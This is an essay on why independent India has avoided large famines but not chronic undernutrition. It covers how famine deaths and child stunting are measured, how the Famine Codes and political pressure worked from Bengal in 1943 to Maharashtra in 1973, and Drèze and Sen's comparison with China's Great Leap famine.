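# India's record of preventing famine while tolerating chronic undernutrition

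## Famine, chronic undernutrition and how each is measured

India has had no large-scale famine since it became independent in 1947. Yet about three in ten of its children under five are stunted, meaning much shorter than healthy children of the same age, usually because they have eaten too little or fallen ill too often for most of their lives. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen contrasted India's success in preventing famine with its persistent hunger, and looked to the press and electoral politics for an explanation. Testing that explanation requires measuring famine and undernutrition carefully, because demographers count famine deaths and nutritionists detect lasting undernutrition by different methods.

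### Famine and excess deaths

A famine is mass hunger that sharply raises a population's death rate over a limited period. Ó Gráda (2007), in *Making Famine History*, defines it as a widespread lack of food that leads directly to extra deaths from starvation or from illnesses brought on by hunger. Ravallion (1996), in *Famines and Economics*, defines it as an unusually high risk of death together with an unusually severe threat to the food consumption of at least some people in an area. Under Ravallion's definition, a country's total food supply need not fall, and the people who die need not be the people who went hungry, since epidemics spread during famines. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths, which is one reason historians disagree over whether some Indian droughts after 1947 should be called famines.

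Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what the death rate of normal years would produce. In an invented district of one million people, 15 of every 1,000 inhabitants die in an ordinary year, which makes 15,000 deaths. If the rains fail and the rate rises to 27 per 1,000 over the next twelve months, 27,000 people die, and the excess is 12,000. Because the method compares totals, it does not require the cause of each death.

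The estimate of excess deaths depends on the assumed normal death rate of 15. A demographer who averages the five previous years, one of which had a bad cholera outbreak, might use a normal rate of 17 and estimate 10,000 excess deaths. Another, who notices that death rates had been falling for a decade, might expect a rate of 13 for the crisis year and estimate 14,000. Ó Gráda gives a real example involving births, which also fall during a famine. Measured against 1954–57, China "lost" about 25 million births in 1959–61. Moving the baseline one year later, to 1955–58, reduces the estimate by a fifth, to about 20 million.

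A famine's estimated death toll also depends on how long deaths are counted. Famines hasten the deaths of some old and sick people who would have died soon anyway, so the death rate can fall below normal afterwards, and counting for another year or two may give a lower toll. Death registration also often fails during famines. Estimates of the Soviet toll in the early 1930s still range from about 4 million to 6 million, and Ó Gráda notes how much they depend on assumptions about unregistered deaths. The size of the area affects the measured rise in the death rate. The district's 12,000 extra deaths would raise the rate in a state of 50 million people by 0.24 per 1,000, which could be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary bad winter.

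### Why starvation counts run lower

A starvation death is one that a doctor or an official attributes directly to lack of food. Counts of such deaths fall far short of excess mortality, mainly because hunger kills mostly through infection. Ó Gráda reproduces a breakdown of the excess deaths in the Irish famine of 1846–50. Starvation accounted for 2.4 per cent in relatively prosperous Ulster and 5.2 per cent in impoverished Connacht. "Fever" accounted for 19.3 and 23.7 per cent respectively, and dysentery and diarrhoea for 11.8 and 16.3 per cent. At Connacht's rate, a careful registrar in the invented district would record about 620 starvation deaths out of 12,000.

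However, no fixed multiplier converts one count into the other. Starvation itself causes a larger share of famine deaths where sanitation holds up. When the German army besieged Leningrad during the Second World War, about 800,000 people died, roughly a third of the city. Few of them died of infectious disease, because the authorities kept public health measures going and the winter was cold.

Officials may also report too few deaths, either because they have reasons to prefer a low figure or because they lack a better one. The governor of Bombay conceded 150,000 famine-related deaths in 1876–78, but a later official inquiry arrived at five million. At the height of the Bengal famine of 1943–44, the Secretary of State for India, the British minister responsible, put the weekly toll at about 1,000 when it was about 40,000. It is hard to say how much of either gap came from concealment and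 how much from ignorance. Scholars still disagree about the Bengal total. Ó Gráda reports estimates from 0.8 million to 3.8 million and a consensus near 2.1 million, while Drèze and Sen use about 3 million. Tolls can also be overstated. A figure of three million circulated widely for the North Korean famine of the 1990s, but the true toll seems to be well under one million.

### Chronic undernutrition

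Chronic undernutrition is a long-lasting failure to get or absorb enough nutrients. Drèze and Sen, who call it endemic hunger or endemic undernutrition, stress that absorption matters as well as intake. How much a person benefits from a given diet depends on their age, work and health, whether they are pregnant, and their access to clean water, sanitation and medical care. For example, a child with constant diarrhoea can eat a fair amount and still fail to grow.

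This condition also kills. The World Health Organization's guide to its indicators, *Stunting, wasting, overweight and underweight*, reports that even mildly underweight children run a higher risk of death. But such deaths occur every year, so they are already included in the district's normal rate of 15 per 1,000. Suppose that two of those fifteen people would have lived if they had been well fed since birth. The district then loses 2,000 people a year to undernutrition, as many in six years as the famine killed in one, yet its excess mortality in each of those six years is zero. Excess mortality measures only departures from the normal death rate, so judging whether that rate is tolerable requires a standard from outside the population.

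### One child's z-score

WHO's growth standards supply such a yardstick. They chart how children grow from birth to age five in good conditions, and *WHO Child Growth Standards based on length/height, weight and age*, a technical account of how WHO built them, presents them as valid for children everywhere, whatever their ethnicity or their families' means. For each sex and each month of age the standards give a median and a standard deviation, which expresses how widely healthy children spread around the median. A z-score places one child on that scale:

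z = (child's height − median height for age and sex) ÷ standard deviation

WHO counts a child as stunted if their height-for-age z-score is below −2, underweight if their weight-for-age z-score is below −2, and wasted if their weight-for-height z-score is below −2. It counts the condition as severe if the score is below −3.

A boy who is 87.1 cm tall on his third birthday is moderately stunted. WHO's *Height-for-age BOYS* table gives a median of 96.1 cm at 36 months and a standard deviation of 3.71 cm. He is 9.0 cm below the median, so his z-score is −9.0/3.71, or −2.4. At his age, the cutoff is 88.7 cm for stunting and 85.0 cm for severe stunting.

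The boy is light for his age but not underweight. He weighs 12.2 kg, and in WHO's *Weight-for-age BOYS* the median at 36 months is 14.3 kg and the −2 line is 11.3 kg. WHO prints these cut-offs directly because the weights of healthy children have a longer tail on the heavy side, so the plain formula does not suit them. Wasting depends on how his weight compares with that of boys of his own height, whatever their age. The entries for 24 months are a good guide, because the median boy on his second birthday is 87.1 cm tall and weighs 12.2 kg. The three-year-old is about the size of a healthy child a year younger, so his weight is in proportion to his height and he is not wasted.

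WHO interprets stunting as the accumulated effect of undernutrition and infection since or before birth, and wasting as a sign of acute undernutrition, usually from too little food or from infections such as diarrhoea. Underweight combines the two, which makes it hard to interpret, and it would have missed this boy's problem altogether. Wasting may be a passing episode for each child yet remain common in the population. Narayanan, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Prevalence of severe and moderate anthropometric failure among children in India, 1993–2021*, found that 8.4 per cent of Indian children under two were severely wasted in 1993 and 9.4 per cent in 2021. Height does not show when a child went hungry, and famine can reduce it too. After the famine in Leningrad, boys aged 10 to 13 in 1945 were about 8 cm shorter than boys of that age had been in 1939.

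A z-score is more reliable for assessing a population than for diagnosing one child, because some healthy children are short. *Prevalence thresholds for wasting, overweight and stunting in children under 5 years* (de Onis, Borghi, Arimond and colleagues, 2018) puts 2.3 per cent of the reference distribution below the cut-off. If three in ten Indian children fall below it, that is about thirteen times the share expected under good conditions, and WHO classes any stunting rate of 30 per cent or more as "very high". The cut-off also misses some children whose growth has suffered. A three-year-old boy of 89 cm is a few millimetres too tall to be counted as stunted, although he may have lost nearly as much growth as the boy in the example.

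WHO's *Child growth standards* explains that the current standards, from 2006, give higher stunting rates throughout childhood than the international reference they replaced, so older published rates are too low to compare directly with recent ones. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the 2006 standards to every round of the National Family Health Survey, India's main household survey of child growth, back to 1992–93.

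### Undernourishment and entitlement

Undernourishment, in current official usage, is the estimated share of people whose diet supplies too few calories. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization calculates it from a country's food supply, how that food is shared among households, and the energy that people of different ages and sexes need, without weighing or measuring anyone. A three-year-old stunted by bad water in a household with ample calories is not included in the estimate. An adult who has eaten too little for a year adds to the estimate but does not change the child figures. Older texts can be confusing because Drèze and Sen use "undernourishment" for a state of the person's body, nearly the reverse of the UN's usage.

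Neither quantity explains why people go without food. Sen explains it through entitlement, by which he means the food a person can lawfully obtain through work, production, trade or public support. The word carries no moral claim. A landless labourer's entitlement is whatever the wage will buy, provided there is work. If a day's pay buys four kilos of rice, a labourer who works six days a week can buy 24 kilos. If drought then leaves landowners with little to harvest, work falls to two days and the price of rice doubles, the family can buy only four kilos a week, even if traders in the nearest town still have full stores. India's Famine Commission of 1880, in a passage that Ó Gráda quotes, described labourers who starved "for want of the necessary money to buy it". Ravallion cites Sen's finding that food output in the Bengal famine of 1943 was only 5 per cent below the average of the previous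 five years. However, the size of Bengal's harvest remains in dispute, and Ó Gráda finds little evidence of famines in which food supply did not fall at all. Even so, a shortage, large or small, does not by itself determine who starves.

### Features that separate the two conditions

Most famines last no more than a year or two, though Ireland's in the 1840s was an exception. Ravallion points out that mass starvation can emerge from a steady decline in living standards as well as from a sudden shock. Stunting has no date of onset comparable to a famine's. It builds up from before birth through many poor meals and infections, no single one of which is decisive.

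Famines also concentrate in particular regions, whereas chronic undernutrition is present nearly everywhere in India at once. In the 2019–21 survey, the stunting rate among children under two ranged from about 22 per cent in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, the lowest of India's 36 states and territories, to about 40 per cent in Meghalaya, the highest. These rates combine the moderate and severe cases that Narayanan and colleagues report.

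If the invented district has 90,000 children under five and three in ten are stunted, it has 27,000 stunted children in any given year, compared with 12,000 extra deaths in a single famine year. The two figures count different kinds of harm, because most of the stunted children will live. According to WHO, they risk slower mental development, poorer results at school, lower productivity as adults and, for women, more dangerous births.

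Recorded causes of death look much alike in famine and chronic undernutrition, because infection dominates both. Age at death distinguishes them better. Young children and people past middle age make up most famine victims, but death rates rise most, proportionally, at the ages that are safest in normal times. Deaths of adults in their prime therefore stand out in a village register, while a toddler's death from measles or diarrhoea after years of undernutrition looks like toddler deaths from the year before.

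Famine is easier for a family or a reporter to see than chronic undernutrition. It empties villages, raises food prices sharply and causes acute malnutrition, which FANTA (2018), a reference sheet for health workers who measure children, describes as rapid weight loss or swelling that begins in both feet. The stunted boy shows neither sign. He is in proportion and, where three in ten children are as short as he is for their age, he does not look unusual among his neighbours. A visitor would take him for a healthy two-year-old. Someone needs his date of birth, a measuring board and WHO's table to find out that he is stunted.

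## How India stopped famines, 1880 to 1987

Before the 1880s, officials in British India often learned of a famine when starving people reached the towns. The Famine Commission's report of 1880, quoted in *Famine Prevention in India* (Drèze, 1988), describes how labourers left their villages and died along the roads, the authorities ordered a survey, and the relief works that followed usually opened too late to save lives. The Commission recommended that every province have written rules for acting earlier. These rules, the Famine Codes, were still the basis of Indian famine relief a century later, although independent India renamed them Scarcity Manuals.

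### Relief under the Famine Codes

The procedure began in ordinary years, when local officers assessed each harvest. A bad harvest was the first warning. Other warnings were a jump in grain prices, unusual migration and families selling their possessions. Officers watched the harvest because field labourers lost their wages as soon as a crop failed, often while merchants still held plenty of grain.

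If warning signs appeared, officials opened test works, small labour schemes that paid a bare wage. They did this to see how many people came. Labourers who had any better way to earn a living would stay away, so a crowd showed that ordinary employment had collapsed.

The next step was a formal declaration of famine, which obliged the administration to carry out the rest of the Code. In the 1960s, the rules in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, allowed a declaration only if more than 1 per cent of the population had lived on free relief for over two months, prices were high, and a growing number of people were turning up at relief works. Written conditions made it harder for an official to overlook a crisis, but someone still had to decide that a district met them.

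After the declaration the government opened large public works, such as roads and canals, and offered a job to everyone who asked for one. The works were supposed to be reasonably close to people's homes and to pay just enough to live on. People who could not work and had no one to support them received direct relief, usually grain and sometimes cooked meals. Officers chose these recipients one by one, which was feasible because the works already employed most of the needy.

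The Commission settled on labour as the test of need after administrators had tried other tests with bad results. Some had offered relief only at distant sites, or only to people who would live in a poorhouse, expecting that those who were comfortable would stay away. Many villagers were so unwilling to leave home that they set off only when they were already weak and prone to disease, and in 1877–78 some died rather than accept relief on those terms. Cooked food deterred people who would not eat meals prepared by another caste, and it was hard to supply to millions. The labour test also appealed to an administration determined to save money, because officials could reduce the number of people seeking relief by cutting the wage. They sometimes cut it too far. One early wage scale, the "Temple ration", came to a pound of food a day, and the government soon withdrew it.

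### Why a wage can stop starvation

Paying a wage works because most victims of Indian famines starved for lack of money. The family of the labourer described earlier could buy 24 kilos of rice a week in normal times but only four in the drought. Six days of relief work at the old wage would raise this to 12 kilos, half the normal amount, even with the price of rice doubled.

Giving labourers money to spend also gives merchants a reason to bring in grain, provided they can transport it. In the famine of 1860–61, a measure of grain could cost four rupees in one market and one and a half in another less than thirty miles away, because there were no roads to carry it. By 1880, according to the Commission, railways had increased the distance from which a stricken district could draw food from about 100 miles to more than 2,000.

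Paying in grain protects workers from rising prices, but the government must first buy the grain and haul it to the site. British administrators were reluctant to do this because they believed, following Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill, that a government that traded in food would frighten private merchants out of the market. But if the whole region is short of food, cash wages push up its price, and people who buy their food but earn nothing from the works are worse off. The direct relief in the Codes was meant for many of these people.

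Drèze finds that efforts to keep local crop failures from turning into famines were very successful between 1880 and 1896. Large famines then struck in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when crops failed across most of the country. Wages on the relief works were too low to keep people strong, epidemics spread, and the government refused to restrict exports or import grain, although food may have been scarce in India as a whole by then. Famines were rare from 1901 until 1943.

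### Bengal, 1943

Bengal had a Famine Code in 1943, but its government never declared a famine. The official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, half of Sen's estimate.

The crisis grew out of the war with Japan. Japanese forces captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off Bengal's rice imports from Burma (Ó Gráda 2010, *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*). To deny supplies to an invader, officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. The loss of the boats ruined many fishermen and boatmen and made grain more expensive to move. In October a cyclone devastated coastal Midnapur. The authorities also gave priority to Calcutta, whose factories produced much of India's war material, and in December they requisitioned rice from mills and warehouses around the city.

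In February 1943 a provincial minister announced that Bengal would have 6.9 million tons of rice against a need of 9.3 million. Officials in Delhi and London preferred to believe that farmers and merchants were hoarding. A search for large hoards found about 100,000 tons, roughly 4 per cent of the announced gap, and Linlithgow, the Viceroy, took even that as evidence that rice was plentiful. By mid-July he had changed his mind and was urgently asking London for imports. On 31 July the British war cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Ceylon for instructions. On 24 September it decided that it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

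There are two explanations for the failure to declare a famine. Drèze writes that the authorities ignored the Codes for political reasons, and that this may account for a large part of the deaths. Ó Gráda writes that Suhrawardy, the provincial minister responsible for food, could not apply the Codes because Bengal lacked the grain for the prescribed rations. The Governor, Thomas Rutherford, gave the Viceroy the same reason in a letter that October. The shortage was real, so the second explanation has some force, but it does not excuse the government as a whole, because the war cabinet had chosen not to send more grain. A declaration would also have contradicted months of official assurances that there was enough food and committed the administration to helping everyone who came forward.

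Wartime censorship made it easier to avoid that commitment. News of the Midnapur cyclone took almost a fortnight to reach a senior minister in Calcutta, and the government withheld the full extent of the damage until January 1943 because the details might have helped the Japanese. It also censored or closed newspapers that supported the Quit India movement, the campaign for an immediate end to British rule, but it did not ban reports of the famine. *The Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language daily, repeated the official line on hoarding for months, turned critical in July and published photographs of the starving from August. In October it complained that the censor seemed to have kept the famine from the British public until about two weeks earlier. The ministers who controlled the ships answered to the British public and could not be removed by voters in Bengal.

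### Bihar, 1966–67

Independent India faced its first threat of a major famine when the rains failed two years running. In both 1965–66 and 1966–67 the country's grain harvest was nearly 20 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Bihar, with more than 50 million people, suffered worst. Its grain output in 1966–67 was about 54 per cent of the 1961–65 average. Gaya district harvested a fifth of its normal crop, and Palamau district about 27 per cent.

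The central government had almost no grain in store. It imported large amounts, mostly as American food aid, and sent much of it to Bihar through the Public Distribution System, the network of shops that sell subsidised grain from government stocks. These shops and related schemes issued about 2.1 million tonnes in Bihar in 1967, up from 0.8 million the year before. Even so, Drèze estimates that the grain available per person fell by about 30 per cent. Government policy made the shortage worse by barring private traders from carrying grain from one part of the country to another, a system called zoning. This reopened the kind of price gap that the railways had closed in the nineteenth century. In August 1967 coarse rice cost more than four times as much in Bihar as in the northern state of Haryana.

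Landless people suffered most. In May 1967 nutritionists surveyed 132 households in seven villages. In the worst-hit areas labourers were eating about 1,210 calories a day, compared with 2,280 in lightly affected areas. The figures for farmers were 1,840 and 2,660. Doctors from Delhi studied 49 patients with famine oedema, a swelling caused by starvation. Only four of the patients owned any land, and five of the 49 died in hospital.

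The Code made public works the main form of relief, but in Bihar they employed only about 440,000 people a day on average between January and June 1967. The largest programme was a free midday meal for children and for pregnant and nursing women, which the charity CARE and the UN children's fund ran with the government. It fed about 2.8 million people a day over the same months. Kitchens run by Indian volunteers fed hundreds of thousands more. These meals saved lives, but they could not start until food arrived from the United States.

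Relief also came late. In Drèze's judgement, Bihar met the conditions for declaring famine by the end of February 1967, if not earlier, but the state did not declare it until 20 April. That was about two months before the monsoon, when heavy rain makes public works hard to run. Hardship had peaked before most of the help arrived. In one survey of which months people had found hard, November, December and January each received more than 360 mentions, while February received 82 and March, after relief had expanded, only 14.

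Drèze attributes the delay in declaring famine in Bihar entirely to politics, above all to the general election of February 1967 and to quarrels between the state and central governments. The Congress party, which had governed Bihar since independence, lost power in the state, and the coalition that replaced it declared the famine. This sequence fits poorly with the theory that elections make governments act. Voters may have punished the old government for its response, but during the worst months the approaching election gave ministers a reason to avoid the word "famine".

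Public argument over starvation deaths put pressure on the authorities. People alleged 2,353 such deaths across India, nearly half of them in Bihar. The government at one point accepted 217, then reclassified them as suicides by "voluntary starvation". Drèze regards this claim as absurd, but thinks such disputes have often pushed Indian governments to act.

### Maharashtra, 1970–73

The western state of Maharashtra, also with more than 50 million people, had three droughts in a row. Its cereal harvest in 1972–73 was 47 per cent of the 1967–68 level. This time the government followed the old rules and offered work for cash to anyone who came. Nearly five million people were on the works at the peak in May 1973, and relative to population, attendance that year was almost eight times Bihar's in 1967. The ration shops were supposed to sell each person 12 kilos of grain a month but sold less than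 four. Traders filled much of the gap by smuggling in grain from other states, and officials let them. In the ten worst-hit districts people ate about 16 per cent less cereal than in a normal year. Large farmers cut their consumption by 18 per cent, almost as much as farm labourers, who cut theirs by 21 per cent. The large farmers had money but ate less to avoid selling their land and animals.

Political pressure for relief was strong. Legislators asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973, and national newspapers covered it closely. Labourers, many of them women, stopped officials' jeeps and surrounded government offices to demand the work that the Scarcity Manual promised them. Local politicians joined in because they wanted credit for the relief work that villages received. This is a clear example of a political trigger, the pressure from press, opposition and voters that makes a government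 start relief. Relief cost about 1,500 million rupees in the year to June 1973, roughly the local price of a million tonnes of grain.

### The droughts of 1979–80 and 1987

The drought of 1979–80 was short but severe. Grain output in northern India fell about 30 per cent below the average of the previous four years. By then the government had large grain reserves, which it used to hold down prices and to pay workers in grain on a huge employment programme. Drèze counts this among the crises in which relief was crucial in averting large-scale starvation, although he thought the country coped with remarkable ease.

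Relief was again under heavy strain between 1985 and 1987. Drèze was finishing his study when the drought of 1987 hit large parts of the country, and he expected the authorities to prevent mass starvation once more. But he wrote that relief in such years did little more than keep people barely alive.

### Did independent India have a famine?

Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, disputes Sen's statement that famines disappeared from India once it had a multiparty democracy and a free press. He argues that, by Sen's own criteria, Bihar had a famine in 1966–67. Sen treats a sudden collapse in food consumption as the mark of famine, and in several parts of Bihar daily intake fell from about 2,200 calories to nearly 1,200. Sen also expects some groups to suffer far more than others, as Bihar's labourers did.

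This evidence shows that many people went hungry. Whether there was a famine depends on how many more people died than usual. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites an official rate of 13.9 deaths per 1,000 people in Bihar in 1967, compared with about 10 in a normal year. In a population of about 52.5 million, the difference is roughly 200,000 extra deaths. His comparison with the Bangladesh famine of 1974 is less persuasive. He notes that Bihar's death rate was close to that of service workers in Bangladesh, but this is weak evidence of how far Bihar's own rate had risen.

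The figure of 200,000 rests on registered deaths, and other sources give different results. Bihar's registered death rate was 33 per cent higher in 1967 than in 1968. However, 1968 is a doubtful baseline, because the harvest had recovered and the death rate may have dipped below normal, as it can after a crisis. A separate scheme, in which enumerators recorded births and deaths in sample areas, found no noticeable rise. In the National Sample Survey, a large household survey, Bihar's death rate was about 20 per cent above the national rate in 1966–67, after being below it in earlier years. Drèze considers the survey result somewhat implausible and warns against reading much into any of these numbers.

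The case for a famine is stronger at the local level. In Palamau, Gaya and Hazaribagh, three of the worst-hit districts, registered deaths rose much more steeply than in the state as a whole, and infant mortality roughly doubled. The statewide average could largely hide a rise of that size in three districts. However, Bihar escaped the epidemics that usually cause most famine deaths.

The drought in Maharashtra is harder to call a famine. The sample scheme recorded an average rural death rate of 14.1 per 1,000 in 1968–70, 14.5 in 1972 and 13.1 in 1973. One later official publication gave 15.6 for 1973, but warned that the figure was uncertain. If the 13.1 rate is right, about 13,000 more people than usual died in 1972 in a rural population of 35 million, and fewer than usual died in 1973. If the 15.6 rate is right, there were about 65,000 excess deaths over the two years. But the same scheme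 had recorded 15.5 in 1969, before the drought, so even the higher rate could be ordinary variation. A nutrition survey in February 1973 found that signs of deficiency were about as common in some of the worst-hit places as among the rural poor elsewhere in India.

Defenders of the Indian record can point out that even the highest of these figures for Bihar is about a tenth of the usual estimate for Bengal, although Bihar lost about half its harvest. That is a large achievement, and without relief many more people would certainly have died. But Drèze objects that a government should not earn praise just for doing better than no relief at all. The evidence supports the claim that India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence, but not the stronger claim, made by officials and some foreign admirers, that nobody starved in Bihar. If the drought did kill 200,000 people there,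 the episode would count as a famine under most definitions.

### Other explanations for the decline of famine

Greater food production is the most obvious rival explanation, but the timing does not fit. Drèze compares grain output per head, with 1961 set at 100, to the dates of India's famines:

| Period | Grain output per head (1961 = 100) | Large-scale famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1893–94 to 1895–96 | 146 | None |
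| 1896–97 to 1905–06 | 140 | 1896–97 and 1899–1900 |
| 1906–07 to 1915–16 | 136 | None |
| 1916–17 to 1925–26 | 134 | None |
| 1926–27 to 1935–36 | 115 | None |
| 1936–37 to 1945–46 | 99 | Bengal, 1943 |

Famines became rare while output per head was falling. The economist Alan Heston doubts the official figures and thinks grain output kept ahead of population until about 1920, but even he thinks it fell behind afterwards. India had no large famine between 1920 and 1943. In 1966 and 1967 output per head was only 79 and 80, lower than in any period in the table. Total production grew quickly after independence, but much of the increase replaced imports or went into government stores. Grain available per person rose from 92 in 1956 to 99 in 1985 on the same scale.

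Imports and food aid were vital in 1966–67, when the government had almost no grain reserves, and without them Bihar would probably have had a far larger famine. In 1972–73, however, the country managed with few imports and little foreign help. By 1979 the government's stocks were large enough to feed people on public works for months. Neither foreign food nor government stocks can explain why famines had become rare before 1943, because the government generally refused to trade in grain during that period.

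Railways were probably necessary to stop famines. They allowed merchants to supply districts where the harvest had failed, and they still carry much of the grain to such districts. In 1977–78 Punjab produced about 53 kilos of cereals per person a month and Gujarat fewer than 10, yet people in the two states ate about 14.4 and 13.4 kilos. But merchants send grain to people who can pay for it. Railways had already evened out prices across India by 1896–97, when a large famine occurred anyway, and trains could also carry grain out of hungry districts for export. Railways made relief wages more effective, because merchants would bring grain to labourers who had the money to buy it.

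A more varied economy should also have helped, since a family with a son in a factory does not depend entirely on the rains. Drèze accepts that this reduced the risk in some regions. But about two-thirds of India's cropped land still had no irrigation in the 1980s, and farm labourers there remained extremely vulnerable. In 46 of 70 drought-hit villages studied in Maharashtra in 1972–73, relief works supplied more than half of the village's income, which shows how little people earned from other sources.

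The relief system is therefore the most convincing explanation for the absence of a large famine after 1947, with trade, stocks and imports supporting it. The system improved with independence, as governments became willing to intervene in the grain trade, treated people on relief somewhat less harshly, and came under growing political pressure to respond. Democracy can explain that pressure, but not why famines had already become rare under British rule. Before 1943 colonial officials usually applied the Codes, although they did not depend on the votes of the people they were feeding. Drèze suggests several possible motives, including fear of unrest, the need to protect tax revenue, opinion in Britain and compassion, but finds no good evidence for choosing among them.

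## Sen and Drèze compare India with China, 1982 to 1989

In December 1982 Sen assessed independent India in "How Is India Doing?", an essay for The New York Review of Books. He credited the country with avoiding major famines and raising life expectancy from 33 years to 52. But he thought at least a third of its rural people were undernourished. Landless labourers fared worst, as they had in the Bengal famine.

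In Sen's account, governments put up with this hunger because "persistent orderly hunger does not upset the system." Families who cannot pay for food do not empty the shops or drive up prices, and as long as few of them visibly starve, governments have no emergency to deal with.

He laid much of the blame on the Indian elite, which he defined broadly to include civil servants, teachers, commercial farmers and office workers. These people would not tolerate a famine, and they responded when reporters found pockets of starvation. But they gave low priority to ordinary hunger and village schools. India enrolled about 8 per cent of people in their early twenties in higher education, compared with 1 per cent in China, but only 36 per cent of Indian adults could read.

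Sen argued that India could do better despite its poverty. Sri Lanka had about the same income and calorie supply per person as India, but it provided cheap or free rice and public medical care, and its life expectancy was 66. The rice subsidies cost no more than 5 per cent of national income. India could have paid for a similar scheme by giving up about a year's economic growth.

China had done far more than India to reduce regular hunger, and its life expectancy was between 64 and 69 years. But demographers had recently begun to estimate how many people had died there in the famine of 1959 to 1961, and Sen cited figures of 16.5 million and 23 million. News of the deaths had taken nearly twenty years to get out. In India, he argued, "even a fraction of that death toll" would have caused a storm in the newspapers and in parliament, and the government would almost certainly have had to resign.

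Bihar's experience in 1966–67 only partly supports this. Even the disputed figure of 200,000 deaths is about 1 per cent of the death toll of the Chinese famine, but neither the press nor the approaching election brought relief in time for the worst months.

Sen repeated the argument in the *Economic Journal* in 1983. He later disputed the view that India had escaped famine by growing more food. *Africa and India* (Sen 1987), a lecture to economists in New Delhi, compared food supplies across countries. In 1983 India had 2,115 calories per person per day, while Ethiopia had 2,162 and Sudan 2,122, yet both of those countries had famines in those years. Differences this small probably mean little, but Sen only had to show that India had no clear advantage.

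### The Chinese famine of 1958–61

Drèze and Sen give the fullest version of the comparison in *Hunger and Public Action*. China's famine followed the Great Leap Forward, the Communist government's campaign to raise output rapidly, which began in late 1957. Villagers worked in large communes and ate in communal mess halls. In 1956 and 1957 China grew 308 kg of grain per person. Output per person was 17 per cent lower in 1959, 30 per cent lower in 1960 and 28 per cent lower in 1961, and it did not recover until the second half of the 1960s. Drought and floods contributed and made it harder to tell how badly the campaign was going, but Drèze and Sen conclude that policy caused most of the damage.

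During the Leap, officials had political reasons to exaggerate their harvests, and local leaders were afraid to report problems. The national leaders largely believed the figures. According to the political scientist Thomas Bernstein, whom Drèze and Sen quote, the national leaders thought in 1959–60 that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

The state took more grain from the villages as a result. Its net share of the harvest was 15 to 17 per cent in 1956 and 1957, 21 per cent in 1958 and 28 per cent in 1959. Averaged over the whole population, the grain left in the countryside fell from about 259 kg per person in 1956–57 to about 184 kg in 1959, a drop of 29 per cent, compared with a 17 per cent fall in output.

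The government also kept exporting grain. Net exports of cereals rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, enough to feed 21 million people for a year at 200 kg each. Grain imports fell from 223,000 tonnes in 1958 to about 2,000 in 1959. In 1960, when output per person was at its lowest, exports still exceeded imports by 2.7 million tonnes. The government did not import grain on a large scale until 1961, when it brought in 5.8 million tonnes.

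Food supplies varied greatly from place to place. In 1960 rural people in Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, had 229 kg of grain each, while those in Sichuan, in the south-west, had 137 kg. Rural people in Hebei, around Beijing, had 122 kg, although townspeople there had 288 kg. Yet death rates were much higher in rural Sichuan than in rural Hebei, because people in Sichuan shared their food less equally. Some mess halls also wasted a lot of food. The demographer Peng Xizhe found severe excess mortality in almost all the provinces whose mess halls the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, had praised.

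Estimates of the excess deaths range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 29.5 million, by Basil Ashton and colleagues, who tried to allow fully for unreported deaths. Peng's estimate, built up from provincial data, is 23 million. These estimates count deaths above the death rate in the years just before the famine. That rate was already lower than in most poor countries, and a higher baseline would give a lower toll. Even the smallest estimate is more than five times the toll that Drèze and Sen give for Bengal.

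### What China lacked

In some ways China was better equipped than India to handle a food shortage. The state already collected grain and distributed it in both towns and villages. Even in 1960 the country grew about 216 kg of grain per person, and Drèze and Sen think the state could have protected people much better by sharing out the shortage.

Sen and Drèze describe India's protection against famine as combining the relief procedure that grew out of the Famine Codes with political pressure to act. Indian ministers know that journalists and opposition politicians will look for signs of starvation and use them against the government, which also gives officials a reason to stay prepared between droughts.

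China's leaders had no independent reports to correct the false harvest figures, and nobody outside the government could hold them accountable for ignoring the truth. In 1962 Mao Zedong acknowledged the lack of information, saying, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below." He wanted the masses to send their opinions upwards so that central direction would work better, which fell far short of accepting opposition parties or a free press.

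The effects of bad information and weak pressure are difficult to separate. China's rush of imports in 1961 suggests that its leaders were willing to act once they understood the shortage. But the famine had lasted for years by then, and leaders who could lose an election would have had more reason to question favorable reports. The Bengal famine, which the British war cabinet knew about, shows that information alone is not enough.

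In the Los Angeles Times (1998), Sen made a cautious claim about the Chinese famine, whose death toll he put at close to 30 million. He found it hard to imagine a country with regular elections and an independent press continuing such a disastrous policy for three more years. This is easier to defend than the claim that only democracies can prevent famine. Drèze and Sen come closer to that stronger claim when they write that British India had the Famine Codes but lacked the trigger for using them. Their account does not explain why famines were rare there between 1901 and 1943.

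### Why chronic undernutrition draws a weaker response

India's political system guards against famine but leaves many people hungry in ordinary years. Drèze and Sen write that open journalism and competitive politics "provide much less protection against endemic undernutrition than they do against a dramatic famine".

One reason is that starvation deaths make news, whereas regular hunger mainly appears in statistics. In the invented district, undernutrition accounts for 2,000 of the 15,000 deaths in an ordinary year, or five or six of the 41 on an average day. Those deaths are scattered across many villages and mostly caused by common infections, so no reporter could pick them out from the other 35.

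Chronic undernutrition is also harder to end than famine. Relief works have to replace enough of labourers' lost income for some months, while ending chronic undernutrition means permanently raising poor families' usual standard of living. This takes more than food. Drèze and Sen single out education, particularly for women, because educated women can make better use of health services and bargain for a fairer share of food within the family.

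A democracy may prevent famines but leave millions of children stunted because the public does not press the government to act on chronic hunger, or because chronic hunger is harder to end than famine is to prevent. China was also very poor and reduced chronic hunger much faster, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation for India's slow progress. But China also had a revolution, land reform and far more centralised power, and a comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

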